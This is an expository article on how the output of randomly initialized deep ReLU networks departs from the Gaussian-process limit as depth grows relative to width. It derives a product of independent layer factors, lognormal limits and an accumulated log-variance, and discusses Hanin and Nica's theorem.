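# When deep random neural networks stop being Gaussian: lognormal and fat-tailed limits at large depth

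## Random networks and the Gaussian-process limit

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and applies a nonlinear function to that sum. Before training, the weights are usually drawn at random, which is called the network's *initialization*. This makes the network a random function, so its output for a fixed input has a probability distribution over draws of the weights. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, explains that this distribution matters in practice because training starts from one such draw, so the distribution describes the initial conditions of training.

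The shape of the output distribution depends on the *width* $n$, the number of units in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and the *depth* $L$, the number of hidden layers. Widening the layers at a fixed depth brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, while adding layers at a fixed width takes it further away by making both very large values and values very near zero more common.

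The *kurtosis* of a random variable is its fourth central moment divided by its squared variance. It equals 3 for every Gaussian, and rare extreme values increase it. For example, a variable that equals $0$ with probability 0.99, $10$ with probability 0.005 and $-10$ with probability 0.005 has variance 1 and fourth central moment 100, so its kurtosis is 100.

Now take a network of ReLU units, which keep positive sums and replace negative ones by zero, and give it the usual random weights for such units. For one output and one input, Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, record an exact kurtosis of $3(1+5/n)^L$. That formula produces these values:

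| Width $n$ | $L=2$ | $L=8$ | $L=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.31 | 4.43 | 34.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.85 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 3.01 | 3.08 |

The kurtosis approaches 3 down each column and grows without bound along each row. A random variance shared by all the units in a layer causes both trends. Writing out the network shows where this variance comes from.

### The network and its random weights

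In a *fully connected* network every unit receives every value from the layer before. For an input vector $x$ with $n_0$ entries, the computation is

$$z^{(1)} = W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}, \qquad z^{(\ell+1)} = W^{(\ell+1)}\varphi\big(z^{(\ell)}\big) + b^{(\ell+1)} \quad \text{for } \ell = 1,\dots,L,$$

and the output is $z^{(L+1)}$. The matrices $W$ hold the weights, the vectors $b$ hold additive constants (the biases), and the activation function $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately. A unit's value before $\varphi$ is its *pre-activation*, and its value afterwards is its *activation*. For ReLU, $\varphi(t)=\max\{t,0\}$. Authors number layers differently. Nica and Ortmann, for instance, start at 0, so their layer $\ell$ corresponds to the output of a network with $L=\ell$ hidden layers.

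The weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $C_W/n$ for some constant $C_W$. The division by $n$ is there because each pre-activation is a sum of $n$ terms, and without it the sum would grow with the width. That leaves the constant. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, chose it for ReLU by following the average squared signal through one layer. With zero biases, the cross terms in the square of the sum average to zero, which leaves

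$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_i^{(\ell+1)})^2\big] = n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(z_j^{(\ell)})^2\big] = \tfrac12\, n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z_j^{(\ell)})^2\big].$$

The factor $\tfrac12$ appears because pre-activations are symmetric around zero and ReLU discards the negative half. Setting $\mathrm{Var}(W)=2/n$ makes the overall multiplier exactly 1. This is *He initialization*: independent zero-mean weights of variance $2/n$, with zero biases. (No ReLU acts on the input itself, so the first layer doesn't need the extra factor of 2. He and colleagues kept it there for simplicity, and it only rescales the signal by a constant.)

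The constant matters in a deep network. An earlier rule assumed linear units and used variance $1/n$. With ReLU units, that rule halves the average squared signal at every layer, so thirty layers shrink it by a factor of about a billion. When He and colleagues tried both rules on a 30-layer image classifier, training stalled under $1/n$ and converged under $2/n$.

He initialization keeps the squared signal at 1 only on average over draws of the weights. Most networks could have a squared signal close to 1, or most could have almost no signal while a few have enormous ones that bring the average up to 1. Which of these happens depends on width and depth.

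### Why width makes the output Gaussian

A *Gaussian process* is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If its mean is zero, its covariance function $K(x,x')$ determines it. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) notes that each first-layer pre-activation is a Gaussian process at every width when the weights and biases are Gaussian. This holds because the pre-activation is a linear combination of Gaussian variables with fixed coefficients. Applying $\varphi$ makes the result non-Gaussian, but summing over many units in the next layer makes it approximately Gaussian again.

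For one hidden layer, the Gaussian limit follows from the central limit theorem, because the output is a sum of $n$ independent contributions, one per hidden unit. The result goes back to Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*. Neal was working on Bayesian statistics and wanted to know what a random choice of weights implies about the function a network computes. In a later talk, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) explains that this limit requires each contribution to have finite variance and the standard deviation of the output weights to scale as $n^{-1/2}$. Neal's original argument established that the limit exists, and Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, then calculated its covariance function for particular activation functions and weight distributions.

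With a second hidden layer, the terms in the next sum are dependent, because all the second-layer units take the same first-layer values as input. The ordinary central limit theorem therefore no longer applies directly. Hanin handles this by conditioning on one layer at a time. The argument below is for Gaussian weights, He initialization and a single input.

1. Freeze layer $\ell$. Each pre-activation in layer $\ell+1$ is then a linear combination of Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients. So, given layer $\ell$, the units of layer $\ell+1$ are exactly Gaussian and exactly independent, at any width. They all have mean zero and the same variance,
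$$V^{(\ell+1)} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varphi\big(z_j^{(\ell)}\big)^2 .$$
2. Unfreeze layer $\ell$. Now $V^{(\ell+1)}$ is random, and every unit in layer $\ell+1$ shares it. The units remain uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent: when $V^{(\ell+1)}$ happens to be large, they all tend to be large together.
3. Notice that $V^{(\ell+1)}$ is an average over $n$ units, so it settles down as $n$ grows. Suppose the first-layer pre-activations have variance 1. Each term $2\varphi(z_j)^2$ then has mean 1 and variance 5, and the terms are independent, so $V^{(2)}$ has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{5/n}$. That is 0.22 at width 100 and 0.022 at width 10,000.
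4. Let $n$ go to infinity and replace $V^{(\ell+1)}$ by the constant it approaches. The shared randomness disappears, leaving independent Gaussians with a known variance, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer.

Step 3 is harder to prove beyond the first hidden layer, because the terms of the average are dependent there. Most of Hanin's proof shows that this dependence is weak enough for the average to converge anyway. If the weights aren't Gaussian, step 1 holds only approximately, and the Gaussian shape comes from the central limit theorem.

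Two outputs of the same random network become independent only in the infinite-width limit. Neal's thesis states that they are independent because the weights leading into them are independent, but Hanin points out that this is false at finite width.

### The covariance formula and its proofs

With several inputs, the shared variance becomes a shared covariance matrix, and it settles down in the same way. The limiting covariance obeys a layer-by-layer formula:

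$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = C_b + C_W\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(u)\varphi(v)\big], \qquad K^{(1)}(x,x') = C_b + C_W\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{n_0}.$$

Here $C_b$ is the variance of the biases, and $(u,v)$ is a pair of zero-mean Gaussians with variances $K^{(\ell)}(x,x)$ and $K^{(\ell)}(x',x')$ and covariance $K^{(\ell)}(x,x')$. The initial condition assumes Gaussian weights in the first layer. Without that assumption, it describes only the covariance in that layer.

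He initialization corresponds to $C_W=2$ and $C_b=0$, which keeps $K^{(\ell)}(x,x)$ the same at every layer. If two perpendicular inputs each have $K^{(1)}(x,x)=1$, their first-layer pre-activations $u$ and $v$ are independent. A standard Gaussian has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ after ReLU, so the next covariance is $2\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}=1/\pi\approx0.32$. Applying the formula again gives about 0.49 at the following layer. At infinite width, these covariances are the same for every random draw of the weights.

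The proofs differ mainly in how they let the widths grow. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri et al., 2017) derived the formula for deep networks by sending the widths to infinity one layer after another. Each layer's input is then already exactly Gaussian, so the induction is short.

But in a real network all the layers are finite at once. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the short induction doesn't cover this case because at finite width a layer's input is only approximately Gaussian, and how fast it becomes Gaussian might affect later layers. Their theorem lets all widths grow together, for any fixed number of hidden layers. It assumes Gaussian weights and a continuous activation function that grows no faster than a straight line. ReLU and most common alternatives meet this condition.

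Hanin then extended the result to any weight distribution with mean zero and finite moments, keeping the biases Gaussian. The details of the weight distribution affect the limit only through the first layer, where the number of inputs stays fixed and there is no averaging over a growing layer. The theorem is now standard, and Huang and Deng (2026) present the same recursion in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

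### Where depth enters

All of these proofs fix the depth $L$ and then let the width $n$ grow. Each layer introduces an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the shared variance. When $L$ is fixed, a large enough $n$ makes all $L$ errors negligible. If $L$ grows with $n$, so does the number of errors, and the proofs do not show that their combined effect vanishes.

Under He initialization, errors in one layer carry over to the next. If $V^{(\ell)}$ is 20% too large, $V^{(\ell+1)}$ is also 20% too large on average, because ReLU passes the excess on in proportion. Each layer also introduces a new error of its own, so the errors compound multiplicatively. Hanin (2023), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, calls the relevant ratio, $L/n$, the effective depth and uses it to measure how close a random network is to a Gaussian process.

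Matthews and colleagues passed ten inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks, drew 2,000 samples from the corresponding Gaussian process, and estimated a statistical distance between the two sets. At every depth they tried, the distance fell as the networks became wider. At equal width, deeper networks were further from the Gaussian process.

They also used gentler settings than He initialization, $C_W=0.8$ and $C_b=0.2$. With these values, an excess in the shared variance shrinks, on average, to 0.4 of its size at the next layer. The gap still widened with depth, so it could be larger under He initialization, which does not shrink the excess on average.

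### Fat tails, lognormals and three limits

A Gaussian variable whose variance is random is *fat-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are more likely than under a Gaussian with the same overall variance. Suppose a coin flip sets the variance $V$ to 0.5 or 1.5. The overall variance is 1, but a value beyond $\pm4$ occurs about once in 1,800 draws, compared with once in 15,800 for a standard Gaussian. The kurtosis is $3\,\mathbb{E}[V^2]/(\mathbb{E}[V])^2$, which is 3.75 in this example. The formula for ReLU networks follows from this expression, because each hidden layer multiplies $\mathbb{E}[V^2]$ by $1+5/n$ and leaves $\mathbb{E}[V]$ unchanged.

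In a deep network, the shared variance is often approximately *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm is approximately Gaussian. A lognormal variable whose logarithm has mean $-\tfrac12$ and variance 1 has a mean of 1 but a median of only 0.61. About 69% of draws fall below the mean, and roughly one in 400 exceeds 10.

Whether a large random network has a constant or a lognormal variance depends on what "large" means, and there are three versions:

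- In the *infinite-width limit*, $n$ goes to infinity while $L$ stays fixed. This is the setting of the Gaussian-process theorem.
- In the *fixed-width limit*, $L$ goes to infinity while $n$ stays fixed.
- In the *joint limit*, $L$ and $n$ go to infinity together with $L/n$ held constant. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, call it the infinite-depth-and-width limit.

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, show how deep random networks can depart from the Gaussian limit, using the simple example of a network with Gaussian weights and no nonlinearity. If each layer has width $n$ and the weights have variance $1/n$, the squared length of the signal after $L$ layers, divided by its starting value, is a product of $L$ independent random factors. Each factor is the average of $n$ squared standard Gaussians,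 so it has mean 1.

In the infinite-width limit, every factor tends to 1 and the logarithm of the product tends to 0. In the fixed-width limit, the logarithm goes to $-\infty$, because a factor with mean 1 that varies at all has a negative average logarithm. The signal therefore shrinks to 0 in almost every network, even though its mean square stays constant. In the joint limit, the logarithm converges to a Gaussian with mean $-L/n$ and variance $2L/n$. For a linear network half as deep as it is wide, the product therefore approaches the lognormal described above, with median 0.61.

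An actual network has a fixed width and depth, so any of the three limits might approximate it. The joint limit is the least understood. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) describes it as largely open, although for a single input and ReLU-type activation functions the limiting distribution is known to depend on $L/n$.

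## How the signal becomes a product of random factors

The random variance that makes a deep network's output non-Gaussian is proportional to the squared length of the last hidden layer's activation vector. For a single input and zero biases, the distribution of this squared length can be written exactly for any width and depth.

Write $a^{(0)}=x$ for the input and $a^{(\ell)}=\varphi(z^{(\ell)})$ for the activations of layer $\ell$. To keep stray constants out of the formulas, suppose the input has $n$ entries, like every hidden layer. (An input with $n_0$ entries only adds a constant factor $n/n_0$.) Under He initialization with Gaussian weights,

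$$\|a^{(L)}\|^2 = \|x\|^2\,F_1F_2\cdots F_L, \qquad F_\ell = \frac{2}{n}\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(v_\ell)\|^2,$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_L$ are independent vectors, each made of $n$ independent standard Gaussians. The number $F_\ell$ is the *layer factor*, by which layer $\ell$ multiplies the squared length of the signal.

Hu and Huang (2021), in *On the Random Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved this identity for networks whose layers may differ in width, with each factor using the width of its own layer. (Their network of $d$ layers has $d-1$ hidden layers.) For the linear network with weights of variance $1/n$, the factors are $F_\ell=\|v_\ell\|^2/n$. The numerator is a *chi-squared* variable with $n$ degrees of freedom, $\chi^2(n)$, which is the sum of the squares of $n$ independent standard Gaussians.

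### Why the factors are independent

Start with the linear network, and let $u$ be the vector that enters a layer. With $u$ fixed, the entries of $Wu$ are independent Gaussians of variance $\|u\|^2/n$, as in the conditioning argument for the Gaussian limit. Therefore

$$Wu = \frac{\|u\|}{\sqrt n}\,v, \qquad v \text{ a standard Gaussian vector}.$$

The right side depends on the length of $u$ but not on its direction. For example, $u=(1,0)$ and $u=(0.6,0.8)$ both have length 1, and both give two independent outputs of variance $\tfrac12$. This is because rotating $u$ has the same effect as rotating every row of $W$, and a row of independent Gaussians with equal variances has the same distribution after any rotation. Li and colleagues build their proofs on this rotational symmetry.

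Squaring both sides gives $\|Wu\|^2=\|u\|^2\cdot\chi^2(n)/n$, which is one step of the product.

ReLU needs one more fact: $\mathrm{ReLU}(ct)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for any $c\ge 0$. This lets the length pass straight through the nonlinearity. With weights of variance $2/n$,

$$a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(\ell)}a^{(\ell-1)}\big) = \|a^{(\ell-1)}\|\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(v_\ell),$$

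and squaring gives the factor $F_\ell$.

It remains to show that the factors are independent. The activation vectors certainly aren't, since an unusually long $a^{(3)}$ tends to produce an unusually long $a^{(4)}$. But fix the first $\ell-1$ layers at any values at all. The weights of layer $\ell$ are still fresh Gaussians, so $v_\ell$ is still a standard Gaussian vector. Its distribution is the same whatever happened earlier, which is what independence means. Hu and Huang state this as a lemma, and the identity follows by multiplying the steps together. (If a layer's activations are all zero, the formula for $v_\ell$ divides by zero. Drawing a new standard Gaussian vector in that case repairs the argument, since both sides of the identity are zero anyway.)

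*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) derives the linear formula slightly differently. The length of $Wu$ is independent of its direction, so one can factor out the length of the first layer's output, apply the next layer to the direction, and repeat.

Hu and Huang checked the ReLU identity on 1,000 random networks with two hidden layers of width 100. They used an input of length 1 and chose the weights so that each layer halved the squared length on average. The identity predicts a mean of 0.250 and a mean square of 0.0689 for the squared length. The sample values were $0.252\pm0.003$ and $0.070\pm0.001$, and the third and fourth moments also agreed within sampling error.

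For weights that aren't Gaussian, rotational symmetry fails and the product is only approximate. For example, if the weights are uniformly distributed and the input has a single nonzero entry, each first-layer unit receives one weight times that entry. Uniform weights have no large values, so the first factor has variance $2.6/n$, compared with $5/n$ for Gaussian weights. Hanin and Nica's formula for general weights contains a correction of this kind only for the first layer, which is also the layer through which the weight distribution affects the Gaussian-process limit.

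### The size of one factor

A ReLU factor is random because both the number $K$ of positive entries in $v_\ell$ and the sizes of those entries vary. $K$ is distributed like the number of heads in $n$ fair coin flips, and given $K$, the factor is $2/n$ times a chi-squared variable with $K$ degrees of freedom. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (2021) uses the same description of a layer for the derivatives of the network.

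The mean of the factor is exactly 1 at any width. Its variance is exactly $5/n$, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = \underbrace{\frac{4}{n}}_{\text{sizes of the positive entries}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}}_{\text{number of positive entries}}.$$

The linear factor has variance $2/n$. ReLU keeps about half as many terms, which doubles this to $4/n$, and the randomness in how many terms it keeps adds another $1/n$. Hanin and Nica cover both cases by letting each unit stay on with probability $p$, independently of everything else. The variance is then $(3/p-1)/n$, which gives $2/n$ for $p=1$ and $5/n$ for $p=\tfrac12$.

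Multiplying the mean squares of $L$ independent factors gives the $(1+5/n)^L$ in the kurtosis formula.

### Drift and diffusion of the logarithm

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\|a^{(L)}\|^2}{\|x\|^2} = \log F_1+\log F_2+\cdots+\log F_L.$$

The terms are independent and have the same distribution, so the two classical theorems about sums apply. (For ReLU, set aside for the moment the rare event that a factor is exactly zero.)

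A factor with mean 1 has a logarithm with negative mean. This is Jensen's inequality, and a small example shows why it holds. Suppose a factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Its mean is 1, but one factor of each kind multiplies to 0.75, so equal numbers of ups and downs leave the signal smaller. For a wide ReLU layer, write $F=1+\delta$ with $\delta$ small. Then $\log F\approx\delta-\delta^2/2$, so

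$$\mathbb{E}[\log F]\approx-\frac{5}{2n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\log F)\approx\frac{5}{n}.$$

The corresponding values for a linear layer are $-1/n$ and $2/n$.

By the law of large numbers, the sum divided by $L$ approaches the mean of a single term. This gives the rate at which the signal shrinks in the fixed-width limit: the logarithm falls roughly in proportion to depth, so the shrinkage is exponential. (Hanin and Nica's paper prints the limit of the logarithm as $+\infty$. The sign is a slip, since Jensen's inequality gives $-\infty$.)

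The scatter around this falling line grows only like $\sqrt L$, and its shape approaches a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. For a wide ReLU network, the logarithm of the squared length is therefore close to a Gaussian with mean $-\beta/2$ and variance $\beta$, where $\beta\approx 5L/n$ is the *accumulated log-variance*. This makes the squared length approximately lognormal, and the approximation becomes exact in the joint limit.

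The median squared length is about $e^{-\beta/2}$ times its starting value, so it halves about every $0.28n$ layers, which is about 28 layers at width 100 and 277 at width 1,000. The table gives the lognormal approximation for a wide ReLU network when the signal's squared length starts at 1.

| $L/n$ | $\beta$ | Mean | Median | Networks above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 44% |
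| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 31% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.082 | 13% |
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 0.000045 | 1.3% |

Someone who initializes one network gets one draw, and in the last row that draw almost certainly has a very weak signal.

### A linear network of width 2

At width 2, the linear factor $(v_1^2+v_2^2)/2$ is an exponential variable with mean 1. The mean of its logarithm is exactly $-\gamma\approx-0.577$, where $\gamma$ is Euler's constant, and the variance is exactly $\pi^2/6\approx1.645$.

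After 20 layers, the logarithm of the product has mean $-11.5$ and standard deviation 5.7. The median of the product is about $10^{-5}$, but the mean is still exactly 1. Only about 1.5% of networks lengthen the signal. About half of the mean comes from the roughly one in 50,000 networks whose product exceeds 5,000, so the average product of a thousand random networks would probably be far below 1.

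A lognormal fit describes the bulk of this distribution well but gets the mean badly wrong. A lognormal variable whose logarithm has mean $-11.54$ and variance $32.9$ has a mean of $e^{-11.54+32.9/2}\approx135$, while the true mean is 1. The error arises because the central limit theorem is accurate near the middle of the distribution of the logarithm, but the mean of the product depends on values far out to the right. A lognormal has mean 1 only when its log-mean is minus half its log-variance. At width 2, the log-mean is $-0.577$ per layer and minus half the log-variance is $-0.822$ per layer. In wide layers the two nearly coincide, which is why the table above could use the lognormal with mean 1.

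### Random matrix products and Lyapunov exponents

Mathematicians were studying the fixed-width limit long before anyone applied it to neural networks. A linear network multiplies its input by $W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}$, a product of independent random matrices. Furstenberg and Kesten (whose work Hanin and Nica take as a starting point) gave general conditions under which

$$\frac1L\log\big\|W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}\big\|$$

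settles down to a constant as $L$ grows. Here the norm is the largest amount by which the product stretches any vector of length 1. The constant is the top *Lyapunov exponent*, an exponential growth rate per layer. An $n\times n$ product has $n$ such exponents, which describe growth in different directions, and a theorem of Oseledets gives conditions under which all of them are constants too.

A fixed input almost always has some component along the direction that grows fastest. After many layers that component dominates, so the signal grows or shrinks at the rate given by the top exponent. This exponent describes the signal's length, whereas $F$ multiplies its squared length, so the exponent equals $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\log F]$. Its value is $-0.289$ for the linear network of width 2 and about $-1/(2n)$ for a wide one.

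The exponent tends to 0 as the width grows, consistent with the Gaussian-process limit, where the signal doesn't shrink. But a rate that holds for very large $L$ at fixed $n$ doesn't describe a network whose depth and width are comparable, because the scatter around the rate matters there. Hanin and Nica note that the order in which depth and width go to infinity doesn't affect the overall distribution of the exponents. It does affect finer details, including the fluctuations of the largest exponent, which determine how much the signal length varies between networks.

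### When a ReLU layer switches off

A ReLU network can lose its signal completely. If all $n$ pre-activations in a layer are negative, the layer outputs zeros, and with zero biases every later layer does too. A linear network keeps a nonzero signal with probability 1, because a Gaussian vector is nonzero with probability 1.

Each pre-activation is negative with probability $\tfrac12$, independently of the others, so a layer switches off with probability $2^{-n}$. The signal survives $L$ layers with probability

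$$\big(1-2^{-n}\big)^L.$$

For $n=10$ and $L=1{,}000$ this is about 0.38. At any fixed width it tends to 0 as the depth grows, so the signal eventually becomes exactly zero. Because a ReLU layer can set the signal to zero, $\log F$ has mean $-\infty$, and the drift and lognormal shape hold only for networks whose signal is still nonzero. The mean squared length over all networks stays at its starting value, so at width 10 and depth 1,000 the mean over networks with a nonzero signal is $1/0.38\approx2.7$ times that value.

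Extinction is rarely the main problem, though. It typically takes around $2^n$ layers, while the ordinary drift halves the median squared length about every $0.28n$ layers. At width 100, the chance that any of 200 layers switches off is about $1.6\times10^{-28}$. At width 10, the drift among surviving networks is about $-0.31$ per layer, slightly steeper than the wide-layer estimate of $-0.25$. After 1,000 layers, the typical survivor has a squared length of order $10^{-134}$ times its starting value, which a computer working in single precision would round to zero.

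### Averaging over many inputs

Everything so far follows one input through the network. Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, studied a related quantity for a whole dataset. Let $M_\ell$ be the squared activation in layer $\ell$, averaged over the units and all the inputs, so that its only randomness comes from the weights. The paper also covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. For these networks, $M_\ell$ is also averaged over positions.

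Labatie's Theorem 1 states that, for ReLU networks with He initialization and wide layers,

$$\log M_\ell = \log M_0 - \ell\,m_\ell + \sqrt{\ell}\,s_\ell,$$

provided the signal survives. The drift $m_\ell$ lies between two small positive constants. The random term $s_\ell$ has mean zero, and its variance also lies between two small positive constants. So the logarithm drifts down in proportion to depth while its standard deviation grows like $\sqrt\ell$, just as for one input. A parallel statement covers small disturbances of the input.

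The theorem gives bounds rather than the exact values of the one-input identity, because the factors are no longer independent. How much a layer changes $M_\ell$ depends on whether the earlier layers have bunched the inputs together or spread them apart. Once each layer's expected contribution is subtracted, however, the remainders are still uncorrelated, so their variances add. This weaker property is enough to establish the drift and the $\sqrt\ell$ spread, but it doesn't prove that the logarithm is Gaussian.

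Averaging can also make the fluctuations much smaller. Labatie worked out the two extremes for a fully connected network of width 100:

| Arrangement of the inputs' signals | Drift per layer | Log-variance per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all directions | $-0.000097$ | $0.00020$ |
| All pointing the same way | $-0.025$ | $0.052$ |

The second row is the one-input case, $-5/(2n)$ and $5/n$ up to a small correction. In the first row, a layer stretches some inputs and shrinks others, and most of this cancels in the average, so the log-variance is about $2/n^2$. Real data falls between the two rows. It should get closer to the second with depth, since ReLU layers make the signals of different inputs more alike, as the covariance formula showed for two perpendicular inputs. In a shallow network, $M_\ell$ can therefore stay steady even when the signal of each separate input varies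 a lot.

Labatie's experiment supplies evidence about the shape. It used convolutional networks with 200 layers of width 128 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Labatie drew 10,000 sets of random weights, passed 1,024 images through each network, and recorded the change in $\log M_\ell$ after 50, 100, 150 and 200 layers. The distribution moved slowly downwards and widened, and at each of these depths it was nearly Gaussian. So $M_\ell$ was nearly lognormal, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Wider networks behaved the same way, only more slowly. (A fully connected network of that size with one input would have a log-mean of about $-3.9$ and a log-variance of about 7.8 at the last layer.)

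Labatie argued from this that the Gaussian-process description requires the depth to be small relative to the width. In a wide layer, the factor is close to 1 at any depth. But the Gaussian-process description covers all the layers up to a given point, and the small deviations from 1 accumulate as their factors are multiplied. Labatie's summary is that sums over units lead to a normal distribution, while products over layers lead to a lognormal one.

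That summary is slightly loose for a single unit, because a pre-activation can be negative and so can't be lognormal. It is a Gaussian variable multiplied by the random length of the previous layer, and only the length is approximately lognormal. Labatie's limit also fixes the width and lets the depth go to infinity, which shows that the Gaussian description must eventually fail but not how soon. For a single input, we can calculate this from the product identity. In a fully connected ReLU network of width 128, $\beta$ reaches 1 after about 26 hidden layers, and the output then has a kurtosis of about 8 instead of the Gaussian value of 3. After 200 layers, the kurtosis is above 6,000.

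## Choosing between the Gaussian and lognormal approximations

For a fully connected ReLU network at initialization, the choice of approximation depends on a single number, the accumulated log-variance $\beta$. If the hidden layers have widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$, then

$$\beta=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{5}{n_i}.$$

A layer with no nonlinearity contributes $2/n_i$ instead of $5/n_i$. These terms are the variances of the layer factors in the product identity, and with equal widths they add up to $5L/n$. Once $\beta$ is known, the choice is as follows:

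- If $\beta$ is near 0, use the Gaussian with the variance from the infinite-width formula.
- If $\beta$ is of order 1, use the *normal-lognormal mixture*, which is the distribution of a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent lognormal one.
- If $\beta$ is large, expect almost every network to have a tiny signal and a very few to have an enormous one. At $\beta=20$, about one network in 260,000 supplies half of the mean squared length, so an average over a few thousand random networks will usually come out far too low.

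How small $\beta$ must be for the Gaussian to be accurate enough depends on what the approximation is for. For small $\beta$, the cumulative distribution functions of the mixture and the Gaussian differ by at most about $0.07\beta$. The largest gap is about 0.06 at $\beta=1$ and 0.13 at $\beta=2.5$. The Gaussian is therefore accurate enough for the probabilities of ordinary values up to a $\beta$ of about 0.1. Rare events require a smaller $\beta$, as the example below shows.

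Narrow layers dominate the sum. In a network with nine hidden layers of width 1,000 and one of width 20, the nine wide layers contribute 0.045 and the narrow one contributes 0.25, so $\beta$ is about 0.3. Using the average width of 902 in $5L/n$ would give 0.055, less than a fifth of the correct value.

The formula assumes zero biases and a single input, but the weight variance can differ from $2/n$. With variance $C_W/n$, each layer multiplies the squared length by an extra constant $C_W/2$, which shifts its logarithm by a fixed amount and leaves $\beta$ unchanged.

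### Two networks of the same depth

The table compares the mixture's predictions with those of the Gaussian limit for two ReLU networks with 50 hidden layers, one of width 100 and one of width 5,000. The input is scaled so that the mean squared length is 1, and outputs are in units of their standard deviation.

| | $n=100$ | $n=5{,}000$ | Gaussian limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
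| Median squared length | 0.29 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Middle 90% of squared lengths | 0.021 to 3.9 | 0.68 to 1.41 | 1 |
| Outputs within 1 of zero | 84% | 69% | 68% |
| Outputs beyond 4 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 15,800 |

The Gaussian is a poor description of the narrower network, where the middle 90% of squared lengths span a factor of about 180.

For the wider network, the Gaussian gives the probabilities of ordinary outputs to within about a percentage point, but it still understates the frequency of outputs beyond four standard deviations by a factor of almost 3. The mixture is therefore the better choice for such outputs, even at $\beta=0.05$.

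Both networks have the same depth, so depth alone doesn't determine which approximation to use. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.05 at width 100 would require cutting the network to a single hidden layer.

### Hanin and Nica's theorem

This procedure is based on Theorem 1 of Hanin and Nica. In their model, each unit stays on with probability $p$, where $p=1$ gives a linear network and $p=\tfrac12$ corresponds to ReLU.

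Whether a ReLU unit is on depends on the weights, and Hanin and Nica handle this dependence by flipping signs at random. If the weights are symmetric around zero, reversing the sign of every weight into a unit switches the unit between on and off without changing the distribution of the network. The pattern of active units therefore behaves like a set of independent coin flips.

The theorem requires independent weights that all have the same distribution after scaling to variance 1. That distribution must

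- have mean zero and be symmetric around zero,
- have finite moments of every order, and
- give no single value a positive probability.

Gaussian and uniform weights qualify. Weights restricted to two values, as in some compressed networks, break the last condition.

Let $u$ be the input scaled to length 1, and let $\mu_4$ be the fourth moment of a weight scaled to variance 1, which is 3 for a Gaussian. Define

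$$\beta=\Big(\frac3p-1\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac1{n_i}+\frac{\mu_4-3}{p\,n_1}\sum_j u_j^4 .$$

Then the squared length of the signal, divided by its mean, has approximately the distribution

$$\exp\big(\mathcal N(-\tfrac12\beta,\ \beta)\big).$$

The approximation comes with two separate error estimates. For the distribution, the cumulative distribution function of the logarithm differs from that of the Gaussian by at most

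$$O\Big(\Big(\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i^2}\Big)^{1/5}\Big),$$

provided $\beta$ stays within a fixed range that excludes 0. (Their corollary for ReLU networks omits the exponent $1/5$, although it rests directly on this theorem.) For the moments, the $k$th moment of the normalized squared length is

$$\exp\Big(\frac{k(k-1)}2\,\beta+O\Big(\sum_i\frac1{n_i^2}\Big)\Big),$$

as long as $k(k-1)/2$ is smaller than the narrowest width. At width 100 this covers moments up to the 14th.

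With equal widths, $\sum 1/n_i^2$ is $L/n^2$. In the joint limit this shrinks like $1/n$, so both errors vanish while $\beta$ stays fixed.

For the example with $n=100$ and $L=50$, the error bound for the distribution is 0.35 times an unspecified constant, which guarantees very little. For Gaussian weights, the approximation is much more accurate than this bound suggests. Using the exact layer factor, the logarithm has mean $-1.27$ and variance 2.60, compared with the predicted $-1.25$ and 2.5. The exact and lognormal cumulative distribution functions differ by less than 0.01. The approximation is slightly less accurate for the second moment, giving $e^{2.5}\approx12.2$ instead of the exact $1.05^{50}\approx11.5$.

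The first-layer correction for the weight distribution is small. In the example, switching from Gaussian to uniform weights ($\mu_4 = 1.8$) lowers $\beta$ the most when the input has a single nonzero entry, from 2.5 to 2.476. For an input spread evenly over 784 pixels, the change is about 0.00003. Later layers are insensitive to $\mu_4$ because their inputs are spread over many units, so each layer's correction is of order $1/n^2$ and belongs to the error term.

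### Two proofs, for moments and for the distribution

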